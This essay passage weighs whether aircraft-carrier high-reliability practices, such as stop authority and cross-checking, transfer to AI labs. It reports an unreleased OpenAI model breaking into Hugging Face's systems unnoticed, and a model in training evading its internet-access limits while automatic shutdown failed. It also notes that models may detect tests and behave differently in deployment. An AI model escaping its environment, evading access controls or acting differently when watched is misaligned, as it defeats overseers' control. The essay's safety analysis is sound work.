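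The crew also knew too little about their own equipment. Only 14 of the 22 more junior sailors assigned to the arresting gear had got beyond basic familiarization, and three earned no qualifications on it during the deployment, according to Military Times' *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors* (2025). The ship had too few people to cover the watches during flying, so sailors struggled to find time for supervised training. Witnesses also blamed low motivation and the new onboard Wi-Fi. On the ships the Berkeley team studied, chiefs taught everyone else, but the chief in charge of this gear understood it poorly. He had been trying to earn more qualifications, but a superior wanted him to save some for later, when they would help his career more.

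In the hangar accident, on 28 April, the Truman turned sharply to avoid a missile while sailors were moving a jet that they had untied. Nobody on the bridge had announced the turn. The jet's brakes failed and it rolled into the sea. Investigators thought the sailors would probably have kept it tied down if they had been properly warned. Fine Day Radio reports that the deck was also dirtier and more slippery than usual because constant flying had interfered with regular scrubbing.

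The Berkeley team would have recognized some of this. The Truman's group had fewer chances to train together before deployment than planned, which left the Gettysburg and the carrier's aircraft less able to work together. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the shooting. Before the collision in February 2025, the carrier was behind schedule, and an officer took it through crowded water so fast that it would have needed almost a mile and a half to stop. Sailors told investigators about a culture of "just get it done", which sounds much like the "can-do" attitude of 1987.

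Lapses in these practices probably contributed to some of the Truman's accidents. An inspector who looked at the arresting gear would have had a good chance of saving the jet. But the accidents don't supply the missing comparison, because investigators went through the Truman's training records after she had lost aircraft, and nobody published a similar account of carriers that had lost none. Some of those carriers' arresting-gear crews may have been just as tired and underqualified. Since the Berkeley team studied ships that were doing well and the investigators studied one that had done badly, neither could tell how common the same habits were in the other group.

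The cable accident doesn't support Perrow's argument much either. Better maintenance would very likely have prevented it, so it doesn't show that such losses are built into the design of a carrier.

### What happened when hospitals tried it

If the practices themselves produce good results, they should also do so in other organizations that adopt them. Hospitals are among the best-known adopters. Roberts's history of the field includes an early example from 1989, when staff at the children's hospital at Loma Linda University in California used HRO ideas to revitalize the paediatric intensive care unit. Their model had five parts: regular audits, rewards that encourage the right behaviour, comparison with the industry's best standards, attention to risk, and a command system that passes decisions to whoever knows most about the problem.

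Roberts calls the effort a success but gives no figures for patients harmed before or after, and describes no similar unit that did not make the changes. Although parts of the model resemble what happens on a flight deck, Carolyn Libuser developed it from an investigation of five commercial banks, so even a large improvement at Loma Linda would have been only indirect evidence about carriers.

Before-and-after results of this kind are hard to interpret. People tend to seek help when things are at their worst, and some of the improvement that follows would have happened anyway. The same caution applies to the failing schools in Wales that Roberts mentions, whose pupils caught up with those in more successful schools within a year of the schools applying HRO ideas. Hospital error counts have a further problem, because staff who feel freer to speak up will report more mistakes, so a ward's count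 can rise while the ward is becoming safer.

*Safety III*, a paper that favours a systems approach over HRO practices, says that American hospitals have made relatively limited progress in reducing preventable harm, apart from a few targeted areas, since 1999, when the report *To Err Is Human* drew wide attention to medical errors. But this national trend is weak evidence about HRO practices, because it combines hospitals that adopted them seriously with others that adopted only the name or nothing at all. A fairer test would randomly choose which hospitals start the practices first and have outsiders judge the harm to patients without knowing which hospitals had started.

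## The argument from flight decks to AI labs

Most writers on AI safety know the carrier research through a summary that Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published in 1999. It has five principles, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, explained to computer scientists roughly as follows:

1. Preoccupation with failure. People study every known failure and near miss, and take a long quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
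2. Reluctance to simplify interpretations. People with different backgrounds offer rival explanations of an event and review each other's work as critics.
3. Sensitivity to operations. A small group always knows what the system is doing, and keeps asking whether its known inputs explain its behaviour.
4. Commitment to resilience. Teams practise handling surprises, which includes improvising with familiar procedures.
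5. Under-specification of structures. Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, anyone may halt operations, and news of an anomaly spreads through the whole organization.

Dietterich presents this list as the Berkeley researchers' summary of their own findings, but none of the carrier article's authors wrote it, and it leaves out much of what the article said. Turnover, which Rochlin and colleagues thought kept the crew teaching and learning, appears only in a mention of job rotation and retraining under the second principle. The list omits the workup and the formal rank that made informal cooperation easier. A general summary would naturally drop whatever was peculiar to the Navy, but the carrier study's best evidence concerns time at sea. A company that reads only the five principles will learn that teams should practise, but not that a carrier's crew practise for months before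 they deploy.

An AI lab can also have as many newcomers as a carrier, which replaces nearly its whole crew in about three and a half years. David Robinson had been at OpenAI for that long when he resigned from its safety team in October 2026, and he was among its longest-serving employees, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. OpenAI's rapid growth probably partly explains why so few employees had been there longer. The Navy copes with so many newcomers because chiefs with long careers teach them, but a young industry has few people with that much experience.

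The fifth principle was later renamed "deference to expertise". Raymond Arnold (2022), in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, worked from a summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's book *Managing the Unexpected*, which uses this name. The new name describes the officer who takes a chief's advice, but it fits the deck's stop authority badly. The twenty-year-old who halts flying is seldom the expert, and a manager could cite deference to expertise as a reason to overrule him.

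### How AI writers used the research

Dietterich wrote mainly about organizations that use AI, such as police forces and armies. He argued that nobody should deploy an AI system where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. His example was face recognition. Over fifteen deployments at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about ten alarms in eleven were wrong. A force can cope with that if officers have time to check each alarm, but they don't have time when a body camera raises one while they are confronting someone who may be armed.

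He also cited the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who reported that the Navy adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Aegis is a highly automated system for defending a ship. The Gettysburg, which shot down one of the Truman's fighters, is also an Aegis cruiser. One accident in decades doesn't show that the practices were useless, but the Gettysburg crew's failure to back each other up suggests that adopting them once isn't enough.

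Later writers applied the research to companies that develop AI. Arnold, writing on the forum LessWrong, wanted to know how a company could work safely on models that are dangerous even to run. After about ten hours of reading, he had found some useful principles but reached no strong conclusion. He credited conversations with the researcher Andrew Critch, and pointed readers to *ARCHES*, a 2020 report by Critch and David Krueger, for some of Critch's thinking.

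Arnold's notes also show how easily readers confuse the safety records of different parts of a carrier. Arnold credits Admiral Hyman Rickover's training programme with sending teenagers to sea on nuclear carriers without any incidents, but puts a question mark after the claim. Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which is responsible for reactors. A perfect record there would not be evidence of safety on the flight deck, where 28 people died on the nuclear-powered Enterprise in 1969.

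*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, lists organizational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk from AI. It names aircraft carriers among the organizations that avoid disaster while running hazardous systems.

### The premises

These writers don't all state the argument in full, but it needs roughly these steps:

1. AI labs do work in which a failure could be catastrophic.
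2. Some organizations do work of that kind and seldom fail badly.
3. Their practices are part of the reason.
4. The same practices would help in an AI lab.
5. Therefore AI labs should adopt them.

President Trump calls criticism of the work as dangerous a "hoax", Japan Today reports. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, wrote that rapid progress in AI carried a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of Robinson's resignation. The argument from flight decks to AI labs doesn't depend on that forecast. The journalist Josh Marshall distrusts both the industry's triumphalism and its prophecies of doom, but in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* he calls it "eminently reasonable" to treat advanced AI somewhat like nuclear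 power or aviation. He considers it reason enough that a lot of the behaviour is reckless.

It is harder to say whether other organizations already do comparable work. If a carrier loses an aircraft, or in the worst case the ship itself sinks, the Navy can still hold an inquiry. The catastrophe Christiano describes might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. No HRO has shown that it can keep the chance of failure low enough for that, and Perrow would say that none could. Still, if labs are going to do the work anyway, a practice that halves the risk is worth adopting even if the remaining risk is too high, though that reduction is a poor reason to start the work.

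The evidence that the practices caused the carriers' record is weak, because the Berkeley group had no unsuccessful carrier for comparison. This matters more for some practices than for others. It is easy to see how four dials in a tower expose one team's mistake, and a lab could easily copy that kind of independent check without waiting for a controlled study. A lab that constantly rotated its engineers because carriers do it would be relying on a much more speculative claim, and could lose a lot of knowledge if the claim were wrong.

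That leaves the question of whether the practices would help in an AI lab, where most of the serious objections lie.

### Where the comparison fails

Carrier crews do nearly the same thing thousands of times, and usually find out within seconds whether it worked. Arnold thought this was the main reason to doubt that the research applied to AI companies. Nuclear plants, air traffic control and hospitals also get fairly clear feedback, whereas AI researchers are trying to build something that didn't exist before.

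Suppose a lab completes thirty large training runs without a disaster. If each run had carried a 9.5% risk, the chance of thirty clean runs would have been about one in twenty, since 0.905^30 ≈ 0.05. So by the usual 95% standard, the lab's record can't rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per run. The Enterprise's 250,000 landings support a far lower limit on the risk per landing. The lab calculation also assumes that all thirty runs were equally dangerous and that the next will be too, but the next model will probably be more capable than any of the previous ones.

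Arnold thought aircraft design might be a closer parallel than flying. Designers regularly produce new aircraft, most of which work, but he didn't know where to find research on how they do it. He suspected that laboratories working with dangerous organisms might also be a better model than flying. Aircraft design is a good suggestion, although its designers have a well-tested theory of flight and can measure the strength of a wing before anyone depends on it. AI researchers have much less theory and measurement to rely on. According to Japan Today, Robinson complained that the industry hasn't even defined alignment, its term for making AI respect human values.

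But besides designing things, a lab runs models, controls what they can access, and watches for and responds to alarms, every day and often quickly. In 2022 Arnold could write that if an AI company had to react in the moment to one thing after another, something had probably already gone wrong. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Carrier practices fit this operational work much better than research. They might help staff notice that a model has left its test environment, but they won't help anyone design a model that wouldn't try to leave.

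Aircraft also can't detect that they are being tested. A fighter that stops safely in a practice landing will stop in a real one if the crew set the arresting gear correctly, so training before a deployment is good evidence of how the deployment will go. AI models are getting better at detecting tests, and Robinson warned that they might behave differently once in use. If they do, a lab could rehearse for months and learn mostly how the model behaves in rehearsals. But some protections don't depend on the model's good behaviour. A model with no internet connection can't go online, even if it detects the test. Carrier-style cross-checking would be more useful for confirming that the model has no connection than for judging its intentions.

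Competition is another difference. The Navy has its own pressure to hurry, which Rochlin and colleagues saw in its "can-do" attitude, but carriers don't compete with each other for customers. A lab that slows down may fall behind its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down and that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan. An agreement would help because no lab would have to slow down alone.

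The five principles offer little help with this problem, because they describe how people behave inside an organization. The older criteria for an HRO began with the demands of outsiders, who could withdraw permission to operate if safety slipped. Robinson seems to have reached a similar view from experience. 华尔街见闻 reports that he concluded the push for safety has to come from outside the companies, and Marshall describes him as arguing for government regulation.

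One reader of Arnold's notes expected most attempts at borrowing to fail. Checklists work in aviation because people understand aircraft well enough to know what to put on them. The reader warned that if a lab imports expensive procedures that don't fit its work, staff will follow them mechanically, then get used to breaking them because nothing bad happens when they do. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The same reader thought that encouraging people to report mistakes, and treating them fairly when they do, would probably transfer, but was wary of deference to expertise, since in many airline accidents the crew were too timid to correct an experienced captain.

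This warning seems right about procedures in general, but a lab can test whether a particular procedure is only symbolic. For instance, it can stage an alarm without telling the staff on duty and time how long they take to act.

The time needed to change a culture is a further difficulty. The hospital programme that most impressed Arnold reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. He found the result hard to believe, but later took the hospital's graph as suggestive evidence that changing a culture takes at least that long, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

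### Trial and error

Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he left OpenAI. He had led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for twelve launches of advanced models. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which the company calls iterative deployment. It releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable."

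He wanted labs to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. The accounts of his essay by 凤凰网, Constantin and Japan Today don't mention carriers or the Berkeley research, so his argument is better read as a parallel to the HRO argument than as an application of the 1987 study.

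The carriers' history complicates his case. Their crews also learned by trial and error, and some of the errors were fatal. So trial and error can produce a very reliable organization if the organization survives its errors and learns from each one.

A defender of iterative deployment could compare it to a workup, in which the crew add aircraft gradually. A lab can release weaker models first and find problems while they do less harm. This defence is reasonable as long as each step is small. But a crew know fairly well how another ten aircraft will affect the deck, while a lab may not know what a new model can do until after training it. The crew also add aircraft when they are ready for them, whereas Robinson complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next".

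The dispute therefore depends on whether a lab can keep the worst result of its next mistake small enough to recover from. If it can, trial and error is probably the best way to learn about a technology that nobody understands well. Robinson thinks labs are losing this ability and now have to get things nearly right the first time. If Robinson is right, experienced people from nuclear plants could help with alarms, backups and planning, but they couldn't supply the missing theory. That is presumably why Robinson also asked for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models.

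OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

### Stopping a training run

Stop authority is perhaps the easiest flight-deck practice to imagine in a lab. One of Robinson's examples shows what it would have to deal with. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but a model in training then got around the limits on its internet access. According to 凤凰网, the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically as it was meant to. Somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm, according to 华尔街见闻.

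On a carrier, the person who sees the danger is often standing next to it. In a training run, software will usually detect a problem first, and the first person to learn of it may be an engineer on night duty who sees a warning on a screen and doesn't know whether it is real. Most warnings may well be false, and the engineer will be tempted to investigate before halting the run. But an AI agent can do a great deal in that time. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, and it is a reason for a rule that people halt the run first and look for the cause afterwards.

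The cost of a halt also favours that rule. If a needless halt costs *C* and a halt would prevent a real breach costing *L*, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds *C*/*L*. If a halt wastes a million dollars' worth of computing and a breach would do a billion dollars of damage, the engineer should stop the run whenever that chance exceeds one in a thousand. Even an alarm as unreliable as the South Wales police's face recognition, which was right about one time in eleven, is well above that threshold. A lab can also wait longer than a ship can, because aircraft circling a closed deck eventually run out of fuel, while engineers can resume training from the latest saved copy of the model. Halting a model that customers are already using would be more expensive, because their work stops too.

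Anyone watching the run should be able to order a halt, including junior staff and people outside the team training the model, and software should be able to trigger one too. Dietterich suggested that AI systems also monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, with the power to halt operations if they find either. Automatic stops are faster than people, but OpenAI's failed when it was needed, so a lab needs manual stops as well. Those are useful only if the person who sees the alarm feels free to order one.

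On a carrier, superiors don't punish a sailor for a mistaken halt. An engineer who stops an expensive run the week before a launch would need the same assurance, and would have to believe it. Staff judge such promises partly by how the company treats people in other disputes. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that the reporting didn't connect the dismissals with Robinson's departure. Joshua Achiam, formerly the company's chief futurist, objected that OpenAI hadn't explained what kind of information could justify dismissing them. Even if the dismissals were fair, colleagues who can't tell what the three did wrong may become more cautious about challenging decisions.

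Restarting a run should be much harder than stopping it. The sailor has authority only to suspend flights, and the engineer's authority should be just as narrow, so that the person who raised the alarm doesn't have to decide alone when the danger has passed. A manager whose deadline is slipping is also a poor choice to make that decision. A lab could give it to someone outside the project who has seen an explanation of the anomaly and checked that the repair works. If nobody can explain the anomaly, the run should stay stopped, though a lab in a race will find the rule hardest to keep in that case.
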